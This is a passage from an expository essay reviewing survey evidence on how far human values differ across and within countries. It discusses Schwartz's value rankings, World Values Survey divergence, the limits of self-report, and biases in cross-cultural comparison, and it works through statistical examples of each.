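For teachers, the variance between the ten average ratings is about 0.54, and the variance between nations, averaged over the ten values, is about 0.18. The formula gives 0.87, close to the average correlation that Schwartz and Bardi found. A nation's ratings can therefore differ quite a bit from the average ratings and still correlate highly with them, because almost nobody rates power nearly as high as benevolence.

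Among only the six values with the highest international averages, the correlation drops to about 0.55 for the Singaporean teachers and 0.46 for the American students. Some drop is inevitable because these values are rated closer together, and a correlation based on six points is imprecise. But most moral and political disagreements involve values that both sides rate highly, such as freedom and security, and the common ranking is a much weaker guide to these.

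### Where conformity comes first

The clearest departures from the ranking came from Africa. In every black African sample of teachers or students, conformity ranked first and self-direction was unusually low. Student samples from Fiji and the Philippines showed the same pattern. African students had an average correlation of 0.73 with the international ratings, and Ugandan students had the lowest, 0.57. Average correlations among the African samples were above 0.9, so this looks like a second ranking rather than just random variation around the first.

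Schwartz and Bardi suggest that household size explains the low correlations. Many of these students and teachers grew up in households of more than ten people, with several generations and children of different mothers. Such households run more smoothly if their members obey shared rules, and they give children little privacy in which they might develop a sense of independence. This explanation is plausible but tentative, and unreliable answers may also have contributed. In a few samples, including those from Uganda, Nigeria and Fiji, people's ratings did not clearly separate some of the ten values.

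The exception also shows a gap in the most representative data. South Africa was the only African country among the 13 nations, and its sample consisted of employed white people in one town. That sample had the highest correlation of the 13, at 0.97. Several countries also had small adult samples, such as China's, which consisted of 208 factory workers in Shanghai.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined how far countries differ in their value priorities and how far people within a country share them. They analysed the Schwartz Value Survey for 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, the Portrait Values Questionnaire for 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey data for 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture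 determines values.

People rated values linked to autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important, and their ratings agreed closely. Only conformity fit the idea that a culture is a set of values that its members share and outsiders do not. Fischer and Schwartz also tested whether people's answering habits had produced these results and concluded that they had not.

Countries can have similar average values even when people within each country disagree widely. The high agreement on autonomy, relationships and competence is therefore better evidence for a narrow cluster than the small differences between countries are.

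### Where countries differ most

The World Values Survey covers many subjects that Schwartz's questionnaires leave out. Forty of its questions about values, broadly understood, appeared in all seven rounds between 1981 and 2022. In the 76 countries that took part more than once, 406,185 people answered them. Over that period, country averages moved apart on 27 of the 40.

Countries moved apart most on what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. The standard deviation of country averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Divorce, abortion and suicide were also among the seven subjects on which countries diverged most.

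Australia and Pakistan illustrate the change. When each first took part, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By their latest rounds, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan. The average rating of how justifiable divorce is, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia and from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan.

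Rising incomes have not had the same effect on values everywhere. Between 2000 and 2020, income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. The values of rich Western countries have diverged from those of other countries, while neighbouring countries have become more alike.

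Changes in which countries took part do not explain the trend. In 33 countries with data from each of the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s but did not move measurably further apart in the 2010s, so the divergence may have slowed. Disagreement within countries grew in some and shrank in others, with no general increase.

This counts against the expectation that people's stated priorities converge as they gain access to the same information, but it does not refute the claim that values would form a narrow cluster after reflection. Having more access to films and websites is far from having full information, and few respondents had thought about divorce at length in the intervening years.

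For *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015) gave 8,883 people in 33 countries a questionnaire with items from measures of nearly 50 psychological variables. Almost all the respondents were college students, and the countries together contain more than two thirds of the world's population. Countries differed most on religion, things people regularly do, family roles and living arrangements, and ethnonationalism, the view that a nation belongs to one ethnic group. They differed less on moral principles and materialism, and less still on Schwartz's values and general beliefs about how the world works.

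Students from different countries probably resemble each other more than the general populations of those countries do, which would make the countries look more alike than they are. Saucier and colleagues also had room for only one item for each of Schwartz's ten values. A single item is less reliable than the several the full questionnaire uses for each value, and this lower reliability also makes countries look more alike.

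The latest World Values Survey data avoid the first problem because their samples are designed to represent whole populations. The seventh round, combined with its European counterpart, covers about 147,000 people in 88 countries. Religion and sexuality are again among the subjects on which country matters most, along with social trust and beliefs about outsiders. Country matters less for economic values, views of science, and the qualities people want in children. That last result is compatible with the growing divide over obedience, because obedience is only one of the qualities listed, along with others such as hard work and responsibility.

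Published estimates of the share of variation in people's psychology associated with their culture range from about 2% to 36%. Some of that range must come from the choice of subjects.

### Singing on the bus

Nearly all of these questions concern either broad principles or heated controversies. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) instead reports a survey about 15 ordinary behaviours, such as singing, flirting, eating and arguing, in each of 10 settings, such as a bus, a library and a funeral. Each of the 25,422 participants, from 90 societies, rated a random selection of the 150 combinations from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

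The researchers also measured how each society weighs protecting individuals against preserving the group. They gave participants dilemmas, such as what is right when someone must either cause a person pain or be disloyal to their kin. Participants answered on a five-point scale from definitely one option to definitely the other.

Societies that gave more weight to protecting individuals were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but less permissive about behaviour that harms or disturbs others in a particular setting. Someone from such a society might accept swearing in a park but object to a loud phone call in a library. Answers from 26 of the same societies twenty years earlier show that norms have since become more permissive overall, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate acts.

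To find out why people object, the researchers asked some participants to choose the main problem with each behaviour from options such as that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or made no sense. They divided the societies in half by how much weight each gave to individuals, and people in both halves saw similar problems in the same acts. People across cultures seem to recognise much the same objections but weigh them differently.

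This supports the suggestion that humans share a set of values but rank them differently, a distinction often missed in disputes about whether humans share "the same values". But the study's participants had an average age of 27, and most of those who reported whether they were students said they were. In Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, the survey also left out the dilemmas about breaking a religious rule or a strong tradition, on which one would expect the two countries to stand out. The researchers estimated those answers from the participants' other responses.

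### Why the surveys disagree

Schwartz's questionnaires ask whether abstract values such as politeness and freedom are important, while the surveys with the widest gaps between countries cover divorce, churchgoing, or who should live with whom. People who agree on an abstract value can apply it in opposite ways. Two mothers may both put their families' welfare first, but one may think this requires her daughter to marry young and the other that it requires her daughter to finish university.

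Hanel (2016), in *Human values and value instantiations*, studied concrete examples of values, such as the acts or situations that come to mind when someone thinks of helpfulness. He compared these instantiations in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to see whether countries that appear to share similar abstract values differ in their concrete examples of them.

People in different countries sometimes understood the same value differently. Hanel found that people in the United Kingdom tended to associate creativity with art and not with science, but he did not find this tendency in Brazil. A Briton and a Brazilian who both rate creativity as very important may therefore be endorsing somewhat different things. Hanel also found, however, that whether this difference appears may depend on how researchers present art and science.

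Overall, the examples people associated with a value varied more within each of the three countries than between them. Concreteness alone therefore does not produce large national differences, which is a problem for the simplest way to reconcile the surveys, that humans agree in the abstract and cultures differ in the concrete. The large national differences are concentrated in religion, sex and the family, where laws, religious institutions and relatives all press people towards a common answer. No comparable institution gives Brazilians a common set of examples of creativity.

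The studies also use different statistics. Schwartz and Bardi correlate each nation's ratings of a whole set of values with a common pattern, and a nation can correlate highly with that pattern while differing greatly from it on one value. The evidence for divergence comes from analysing answers to one question at a time. If all countries agreed that family matters more than politics but disagreed more each decade about divorce, a correlation across many subjects might barely change.

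The findings may also differ partly because Schwartz and Bardi used data from 1988 to 1998, before much of the divergence in the World Values Survey had taken place. Later studies rarely use the same questions, so these comparisons alone can't show whether the common ranking would now look weaker.

The wider gaps on concrete questions do not show that terminal values differ widely. A Pakistani and an Australian may disagree about divorce because their beliefs or norms differ. Abstract questions remove most of these influences, but they leave each respondent to decide what the words mean.

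### Is agreement on kindness cheap?

A sceptic can object that the common ranking shows very little, because almost everyone will say that helpfulness and honesty are important, and saying so requires no sacrifice. Schwartz and Bardi's own explanation of the ranking leaves room for this objection. They argue that every society needs people to cooperate, to work productively and to satisfy some of their own desires, in that order of importance, and so it teaches them to prize benevolence and distrust power. They describe this as an account of why certain values are socially desirable across nations. They deny that respondents were merely trying to look good, but a society that needs people to cooperate also needs them to say that cooperation is good.

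The questionnaire could detect disagreement, and did in the African samples that ranked conformity above benevolence, so the objection is too strong if it means that disagreement could not have appeared. It also isn't obvious that self-direction should rank near the top, since many moral traditions praise obedience more than independence. The questionnaire could also have found a nation whose people prized power above everything else, but none of the 63 nations came close.

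Schwartz and Bardi also reply that people's ratings correlate with their behaviour. Studies in about twenty countries have linked scores on the questionnaire to voting, choice of career, religious observance, cooperation and much else. These links are good evidence that *differences* in the ratings mean something, but they cannot show the same for the ranking that people have in common. If everyone rated benevolence at 6, that rating would not correlate with any behaviour, whether or not people meant it.

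The objection is strongest for kindness, because the questionnaire splits it into benevolence, toward people one sees often, and universalism, toward everyone else. Nearly all nations agree on benevolence, but the American students prized it and still rated concern for strangers far below the average. Most arguments about immigration or foreign aid are about how far concern should extend, which a high rating for helpfulness does not settle.

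Questions that make people choose between values prevent them from approving of everything. For example, someone who must either hurt a person or betray their kin cannot endorse both care and loyalty. The dilemmas are imaginary, so respondents still face no consequences for their answers. The 90 societies in the everyday-norms survey differed on dilemmas of this kind, and these differences accounted for much of the variation in what they permit. People can therefore agree on which values are good and still disagree about what to give up for them.

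### Cultures without shared values

If people within a country differ nearly as much as people across the world, national culture is hard to define. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who have worked extensively with the World Values Survey, argue that differences between countries are much larger than those within them. However, their map of the world's cultures is based on answers about God, abortion, homosexuality, respect for authority and similar topics, which are among the topics that divide countries most. Of Schwartz's ten values, only conformity fits the idea of a culture as something its members have in their minds and outsiders lack.

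Schwartz has come to see culture as external to individuals, a set of normative expectations built into a society's institutions, such as its schools, firms, laws and courts, that affect everyone who lives there. On this view, members of a culture need not share the same values. Workers in a country whose companies promote strictly by seniority may care about achievement as much as workers anywhere, but they have less reason to compete. The system shapes what they do even if some of them resent it.

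This is why Schwartz describes cultures with different dimensions from the ones he uses for individuals. The cultural dimensions concern problems a society has to settle, such as how far people should be independent of their groups and whether power should be distributed equally. Schwartz and Bardi had already warned researchers not to compare cultures on the ten individual values.

This would let a defender of the narrow-cluster claim accept large differences between societies without concluding that their members want different things. People with similar priorities can live under different institutions, just as drivers with the same preferences keep to opposite sides of the road in France and Britain. But institutions also shape what people care about. Researchers also usually measure a society's expectations by averaging its members' answers to value questionnaires, so they use the same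 ratings as evidence of both what people want and what their society demands of them.

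## Why people's reports of their own values can be wrong

Every survey described so far relies on respondents to report their own values. In *Self-Knowledge*, a review of psychological research, Wilson and Dunn give two broad reasons why people may not know themselves. People may not want to face what they care about, and they have no conscious access to much of what goes on in their minds.

These mistakes can bias a test of the narrow-cluster claim in either direction. Random mistakes make people's values look more varied than they are, while a wish to look good can make them look more alike. But if different countries admire different things, that same wish can make people within each country look more alike and countries look further apart.

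### Knowing what one likes and knowing why

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

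Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation explain their choice by considering what would plausibly make someone prefer a pair of stockings, not by looking inward for the cause. The explanation will be right if the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and wrong if it is something like position, which few people expect to matter.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. They doubted only that people can observe the processes behind these evaluations. A shopper in their stocking study knows that she prefers the fourth pair, even if she is wrong about why, so the study does not show that introspection fails in general, although people often cite it as evidence for that.

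This is a serious problem for measuring terminal values. A nurse can report that she values her job without knowing why she values it. But to report whether she values it for itself or for the respect it brings, she has to know why, and Nisbett and Wilson found that people lacked this kind of knowledge.

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of making it. On this view, a shopper might accurately describe how she compared the fabrics even though their position affected which one seemed best. This may be a sound defence of introspection, but it doesn't help researchers much in identifying terminal values, because they need to know what the choice depended on.

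People can also fail to notice that their evaluations have changed. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell that Nisbett and Wilson describe, students wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had freely chosen to do so. Their opinions shifted towards what they had written, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. Students in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

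If people explain their motives with theories learned from those around them, members of the same culture will tend to give similar explanations even when their motives differ. In Nisbett and Wilson's example of a party with a loud band, an 18-year-old would say that the music made the party better, while a 40-year-old asked to imagine being there would expect it to make the party worse. Asking people why they want things may therefore understate differences within a culture and overstate differences between cultures.

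Misunderstanding the question can instead make people seem to disagree more than they do. In his talk *Intrinsic Values*, Greenberg (2018) reports asking Americans which of 60 things they valued for their own sake and not for their consequences. Of the respondents, 74% chose their own happiness, 60% chose humans being kind to each other, and 49% chose people suffering less. Many probably struggled to separate terminal from instrumental values, so the last figure is weak evidence that Americans are evenly split over whether other people's suffering matters in itself. Greenberg tried to screen out people who misunderstood the idea, but he still advises treating the results with caution. If a share p of people answer yes to a question, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. So if confused people guess yes or no with equal probability, their answers look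 the same as the greatest possible disagreement.

People report what influences their choices more accurately when those influences are easy to see. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers used the choices to estimate the weight each person gave each attribute, then compared these estimates with the weights the person reported. Individual correlations averaged 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a third, where people chose between movies. Decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes.

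Common sense about what people want in a home does not fully explain this accuracy. Morris and colleagues showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them according to how well they guessed that person's weights. These observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, so people seem to know something about their own priorities that an observer doesn't. But the choosers knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and few people would be ashamed to admit wanting a good kitchen. A woman deciding whether to give up her career to care for her father has no list of nine attributes in front of her, and she may not want to admit some of what sways her.

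### Answers made up on the spot

People can answer a survey question they have never thought about. The best-known study of this, Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), analysed the answers of Americans who were asked the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random.

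Converse considered a model in which some people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. If s is the share with fixed opinions, then:

share on the same side both times = s + (1 − s)/2

Setting this to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so only 30% would have a real opinion on a typical question. Converse estimated the share was below 20% for the question of whether government or private companies should handle matters such as housing and electricity.

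People's answers matched about as well four years apart as two years apart. This supports Converse's model, in which some people never change their answers and the rest guess afresh each time. If people had gradually changed their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. The model fitted the housing and electricity question almost perfectly. It fitted the other questions slightly less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who really had changed their minds.

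Guessing can make people appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose that 30% of a country favours a policy and the other 70% has no opinion and answers by flipping a coin. A poll will show 65% in favour and 35% against, even though nobody is against it.

However, Converse asked about policies, many of them remote from daily life. Answers were more stable on school desegregation than on foreign aid, and party loyalty was more stable than any of the policy answers. People who had brought up an issue unprompted also gave more stable answers about it. Guessing may therefore be less common on questions about honesty or family, because everyone has had to deal with those.

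Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, blame the questions instead. They argue that each survey question captures a person's view imperfectly, and that averaging many questions on one broad subject, such as moral issues, removes much of the error. If one question has reliability r, and k similar questions have independent errors, then:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

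If ten questions each have a reliability of 0.3, the average of their answers has a reliability of 0.81. People can therefore have stable preferences even when their answers to individual questions are very unstable.

Averaging does not rule out Converse's explanation, though, because random guesses also average out. Someone who flips a coin on ten questions about the economy will usually score near the middle of the scale, and will usually do so again two years later, so they will look like a committed moderate. If the same 30% of people held firm opinions on all ten questions, half of them always on one side and half always on the other, and everyone else guessed, the reliability of the average would also be 0.81.

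PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate* (2026) describes work by Libby Jenke and Gary King, who shortened the wait between repeated questions from two years to a few minutes. They asked people the same question twice within one survey, with unrelated questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. Rewriting badly worded questions made no clear difference, but people changed their answers less often when they had more time to respond. The rate was close to 50% when they had two seconds and 26% when they had six.

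Jenke and King think human choice is partly random even when people have preferences. They told people that one hypothetical candidate had a three-in-four chance of being the better one for them, then had them vote in four elections. On average, 45% failed at least once to vote for that candidate. Some may have been deliberately spreading their votes to match the odds, so this isn't conclusive. But whether the randomness comes from ignorance, poor questions or the way people choose, it adds spread that doesn't reflect lasting differences between people.

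### What random error does to the comparison of countries

Random error also changes how much of the variation seems to lie between countries. Suppose a score has a total variance of 1, of which 0.10 lies between countries, and a reliability of 0.6. Errors then account for 0.4 of the variance. In a large national sample they cancel out of the average, so practically all of that 0.4 lies within countries. Removing it leaves a total of 0.6 but does not change the 0.10 between countries:

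between-group share before correction = 0.10 / 1 = 10%

between-group share after correction = 0.10 / 0.6 ≈ 17%

After the correction, people's values are therefore closer together overall than their answers suggest, which supports the narrow-cluster claim. However, a larger share of the remaining differences is associated with country, which weakens the claim.

A reliability as low as 0.6 is realistic. On a yes/no question that splits people evenly, the correlation between two rounds of answers is 1 minus twice the share of people who change their answers. With 23% changing, the correlation is 0.54.

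We can apply the same correction to the comparison of sixty countries, where the average d was 0.39 and the average overlap was 84%. If error made up the same share of the variance there, the corrected d would be about 0.52 and the overlap about 79%. Countries would differ more than they appeared to, but most people in a typical pair of countries would still fall within the range that the two share.

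### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test how firmly people hold the moral opinions they report. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave each a questionnaire on a clipboard, with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated topical issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime.

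The researchers printed some of the first page's statements on a slip of paper and lightly glued it over statements with the opposite meaning. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard's back and came off the page. The researchers then asked them to turn back to the first page, read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. Two of these statements had been reversed, so someone who had strongly opposed monitoring email now seemed to have strongly supported it.

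Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once. The average undetected reversal moved a rating by 4.4 points, and people missed nearly a third of reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. Participants who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals, but politically active people noticed more often when the statements were about topical issues.

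Some participants may have noticed the change and kept quiet out of politeness. The researchers tried to allow for this by questioning everyone afterwards and counting any suspicion as a detection. People may also have trusted the form over their own memory. Even if they did, they apparently found it easy to give reasons for the view on the form.

They could do so without giving up any of their values. Most people care about both privacy and safety, so a person who has just argued for one can also argue for the other. The experiment shows that the way people weigh their values in a particular case is unstable. The surveys suggest that people across cultures recognise much the same values but rank them differently. If the weighing can flip within minutes, some of those differences in ranking may be temporary too.

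Ordinary surveys do not reverse people's answers, so choice blindness does not bias their results in a fixed direction. But if a hint about their earlier answers can change people's opinions, a recent conversation or news story probably can too. Influences that differ from person to person widen the spread of answers, while an influence shared by everyone, such as a leading question, can narrow it.

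### Saying what other people approve of

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. Respondents may knowingly mislead the interviewer, or they may mislead themselves. Greenberg has heard people say that they do fun things to avoid burning out, or cultivate friendships because it helps them improve the world. He suspects that they value fun and friendship for their own sake, but that their circle accepts only one or two values, so they justify the rest in terms of those.

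In *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased*, Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues (2018) asked 210 students in Germany to rate the importance of Schwartz's ten values to themselves, their families and their country, on a scale from 1 to 6. The students rated power at 2.94 for themselves and 4.94 for their country, and benevolence at 5.39 for themselves and 4.17 for their country. Further studies in Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom found a similar gap between how people saw their compatriots' values and how those compatriots rated their own.

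The researchers' conclusion that other people are more selfless than we tend to believe depends on people rating themselves accurately. If nearly everyone plays down their wish for power, people may see their compatriots more accurately than their compatriots see themselves. The researchers also cite an earlier finding that prisoners consider themselves more prosocial than people outside prison, so self-ratings could well be too flattering.

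The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's wishes in public because of social pressure. It can reinforce itself, because everyone who hides an objection makes it look rarer and makes others more reluctant to voice theirs. Suppose that ten villagers all privately reject a custom. The first will say so alone, the second will say so once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on, until all ten have spoken out. A neighbouring village differs only in that the second villager also waits for two others, so the first speaks and nobody follows. The two villages have the same private values, but a survey of what people say in public would find that everyone in the first village opposes the custom, while nine out of ten in the other seem to support it.

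Conformity therefore has different effects depending on whose norm people conform to. Suppose that everyone's answer lies halfway between what they really value and a norm:

reported value = (true value + norm) / 2

If the whole world shares one norm, every distance between people is halved. Variance depends on squared distances, so it falls to a quarter. This happens both between and within countries, so the share of variance that lies between countries stays the same.

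Now suppose that each country has its own norm, equal to the average of what its people really value. People's reports move towards their country's norm, which leaves the national averages unchanged. If the true variance is 0.10 between countries and 0.90 within them, the variance of reports within countries falls to 0.225. The between-country share of the variance rises from 10% to 0.10/0.325, or about 31%. The table shows the effect of adding random error with a variance of 0.4.

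| How people report their values | Total variance | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 1.00 | 10% |
| With random error | 1.40 | 7% |
| Halfway to a worldwide norm | 0.25 | 10% |
| Halfway to their country's average | 0.33 | 31% |
| Halfway to a worldwide norm, with random error | 0.65 | 4% |
| Halfway to their country's average, with random error | 0.73 | 14% |

In the last row, random error and conformity nearly cancel out, so the share of 14% is close to the true 10%. Correcting only for random error would give 31%, which is further from the true share.

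National norms can also hide differences. If a country's norm conflicts with what most of its people want, their answers may make them seem more like people in other countries than they are. Worldwide and national norms probably both affect answers. A worldwide norm of kindness may have inflated the agreement on benevolence, and national norms about sex, religion and obedience may have widened the gaps between countries on those subjects. But norms can also change what people actually care about, and to that extent the gaps are real.

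### Getting franker answers

Researchers have developed ways to protect respondents who hold unpopular views. In one version of randomised response, each person spins a pointer that nobody else can see. With probability p it lands on a sensitive statement, such as "I care more about being rich than about being honest", and otherwise on its opposite. The person says only whether the statement they landed on is true of them, so a "yes" does not give them away. If π is the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true, and λ is the share who say yes, then:

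λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the estimator:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7 and 42% say yes, the estimate is 0.12/0.4, or 30%. If only 10% had admitted this when asked directly, the variance would more than double, from 0.09 for the direct answers to 0.21 for the frank ones.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, its standard error is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for honest answers to a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about seven times as many people. Some respondents also distrust or misunderstand the procedure, and a cautious person may say no wherever the pointer lands.

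In a list experiment, researchers randomly split the sample in two. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. The method is easier to understand than a spinner, but it is less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, two groups of 500 give a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The method also doesn't protect people who agree with all five statements, because answering "five" reveals that they agree with the sensitive one.

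Neither method shows what any particular person values, so researchers can't easily use them to study how a person's values fit together. More basically, the methods only remove the fear of being found out. A man who sincerely believes that he doesn't care about status will still deny caring about it when the spinner protects his privacy.

Respondents have less to gain from pretending when they must rank ten values that are about equally respectable. But everyone's ranks add up to the same total, so one value can rise only if another falls. If the ranks of all ten values have the same variance, the average correlation between them must be −1/9, even if caring about one value has no real tendency to reduce care for another. Ranking also hides how much people care, so a fanatic and an apathetic person can produce the same list.

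Researchers can also ask people who know the respondent well. A wife may have noticed that her husband turns down every invitation that would not advance his career, even if he describes himself as a family man. But people who know us can be wrong too. The observers whom Morris and colleagues recruited saw every choice a person had made and still judged that person's priorities less accurately than the person did. Acquaintances may also assume that others are like themselves. The German students' ratings of their families' values correlated with their own at between 0.43 and 0.70, depending on the value. Families are alike to some extent, so researchers can't tell from these figures alone how much of the resemblance the students imagined.

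### Whether value scores predict behaviour

Studies that Schwartz and Bardi cite link value scores to behaviour such as voting, which suggests that people's reports of their values are not worthless. Hanel and colleagues cite studies in which people who gave more importance to power were more prejudiced and had more negative attitudes towards the environment. Those outcomes are mostly attitudes, though, and often come from questionnaires too. When a person reports both her values and her behaviour, a wish to look good can affect both reports and make the link between them look stronger than it is.

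Other reports predict behaviour poorly. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which researchers changed how people behaved and asked about their feelings or motives. In one, people afraid of snakes heard what they thought was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm while they looked at pictures of snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeats, but they did not report being any less afraid. Nisbett and Wilson could learn how reports correlated with behaviour in only five experiments, and the correlation was close to zero in each. The reports were about temporary states that the experimenters had just brought about, and people may know their lasting values better.

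Even an honest and self-aware person's values will not predict a single act very well, because any one act has many causes. Someone who cares about the poor may walk past a collection box because she is late for a train. Random error weakens the correlation between a value score and a measure of behaviour according to this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

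A true correlation of 0.5 between values and behaviour will appear as only about 0.24 if the value score has a reliability of 0.6 and the behaviour measure has a reliability of 0.4. So a weak correlation does not show that people misreport what they value. Researchers can reduce this effect by averaging over many acts, just as they average over many questions.

### What the defence of self-report leaves open

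Defenders of value questionnaires can argue that the answers are not only noise. Most people give the same answer when asked again, and averages across many questions are steadier than single answers. People's ratings of different values also follow an orderly pattern, and the scores predict at least some of what people think and do.

The orderly structure of the ratings is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. Hanel and colleagues tested how well the German students' ratings matched Schwartz's circle, using a coefficient on which anything above 0.95 counts as a good fit. The coefficient was 0.996 for the students' own values and 0.997 for the values they attributed to their country. If people misjudge their compatriots as badly as the researchers conclude, ratings can fit the circle almost perfectly and still be wrong about the people they describe. The researchers reasonably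 take the good fit as a sign that the ratings are reliable, but reliable ratings can be inaccurate. The ratings may fit the circle just because people share an understanding of which values go together.

Stability and prediction have a similar weakness. Shifting every score by the same amount and halving the distances between them does not change any correlation. So if everyone reported values halfway between their own and a worldwide norm, then, random error aside, their scores would be as stable, fit the circle as well and predict behaviour as accurately as honest scores, but with only a quarter of the variance. The defence gives good reason to believe that people who rate a value differently tend to differ in some real way. It does not establish how far apart they are, which is what the claim about measured priorities is about. Researchers who compare countries also have to consider whether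 people use the answer scale in the same way and judge themselves against the same standard.

Even a stable score that predicts behaviour can't show that a value is terminal. Greenberg describes someone who goes into finance because he associates a lack of money with a lack of autonomy. For thirty years he might rate wealth as very important on every questionnaire and work long hours to get it, before realising that autonomy was what he wanted and that the job had left him with little of it.

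## Whether answers from different cultures can be compared

Even people who know their own values and report them honestly can give misleading answers. A farmer in Peru and a teacher in Norway who both rate obedience 5 out of 7 may not value it equally. The word may sound sterner in one language, one of them may give high ratings to everything, or they may be judging themselves against very different neighbours. These problems are mild when researchers compare people who share a language and a society, but they matter a great deal for claims about how much countries differ.

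### Translation and answering habits

Researchers often check a translated questionnaire by having a second translator put it back into the original language, then comparing the result with the original. This catches outright errors but can miss differences in tone, and it can't guarantee that the labels on the scale are equally strong in both languages. For example, the Schwartz Value Survey distinguishes "very important" values from those "of supreme importance". In a language where the second phrase sounds less grand, people will choose it more readily.

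A response style is a habit of using the answer scale in a certain way, whatever the question. Some people agree with most statements, some prefer the ends of the scale, and others stay near the middle. If one group's answers always lie twice as far from the midpoint as another's, the first group's answers will have four times the variance, even if the two groups hold the same views. A country where people favour the ends of the scale can therefore look more divided than it is.

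Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) found a strong halo bias, a tendency to rate oneself favourably on every trait, in Americans' ratings of their own personalities. After correction for this bias, the Japanese scored higher than Americans on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness to experience, and lower on neuroticism and agreeableness. Self-reports of values may have the same bias, since most people like to think they care about honesty and kindness.

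### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

The reference-group effect is the distortion that arises when people rate themselves against those around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) explain it with an example about height in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* A man of 5 feet 9 inches will probably feel tall if the men around him average 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 will feel short among men who average 6 feet. If both rate their height from "very short" to "very tall", the shorter man may give the higher answer.

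The effect can completely hide a difference between societies. Suppose researchers could directly measure, from 0 to 100, how much people care about obedience. Everyone rates themselves 4 if they care as much as the average person in their society, and adds or subtracts a point for every ten points they are above or below that average.

| Society | How much three people care | True average | Their ratings | Average rating |
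|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Second | 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |

About 86% of the true variance lies between the two societies, but none of the variance in the ratings does.

People probably judge themselves partly against their neighbours and partly by other standards. If λ is the weight that they give to the national average, then, apart from a constant:

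rating = trait − λ × national average of the trait

This shrinks every gap between national averages to (1 − λ) of its true size but doesn't change the differences within each country. If λ is 0.5, the variance between countries falls to a quarter of its true value, so a true between-country share of 10% is measured as 0.025/0.925, or about 3%. Conformity to national norms raises the measured share, because it narrows the differences within each country.

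Psychologists commonly describe East Asians as collectivists, who put their group's goals first, and North Americans as individualists. But Heine and colleagues noted that of 76 published comparisons of the two, 42 supported this view and 34 contradicted it, about what chance would produce. They then asked 14 academics who specialised in Japan, none of them psychologists, about 23 statements from a standard questionnaire, such as one about sacrificing one's own interests for one's group. On every statement, most of the experts' judgments agreed with the common view. The researchers kept the 16 statements on which the experts were nearly unanimous.

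Twenty-seven Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada rated themselves on these statements three times, once without any instruction to compare, once compared with most Japanese, and once compared with most North Americans.

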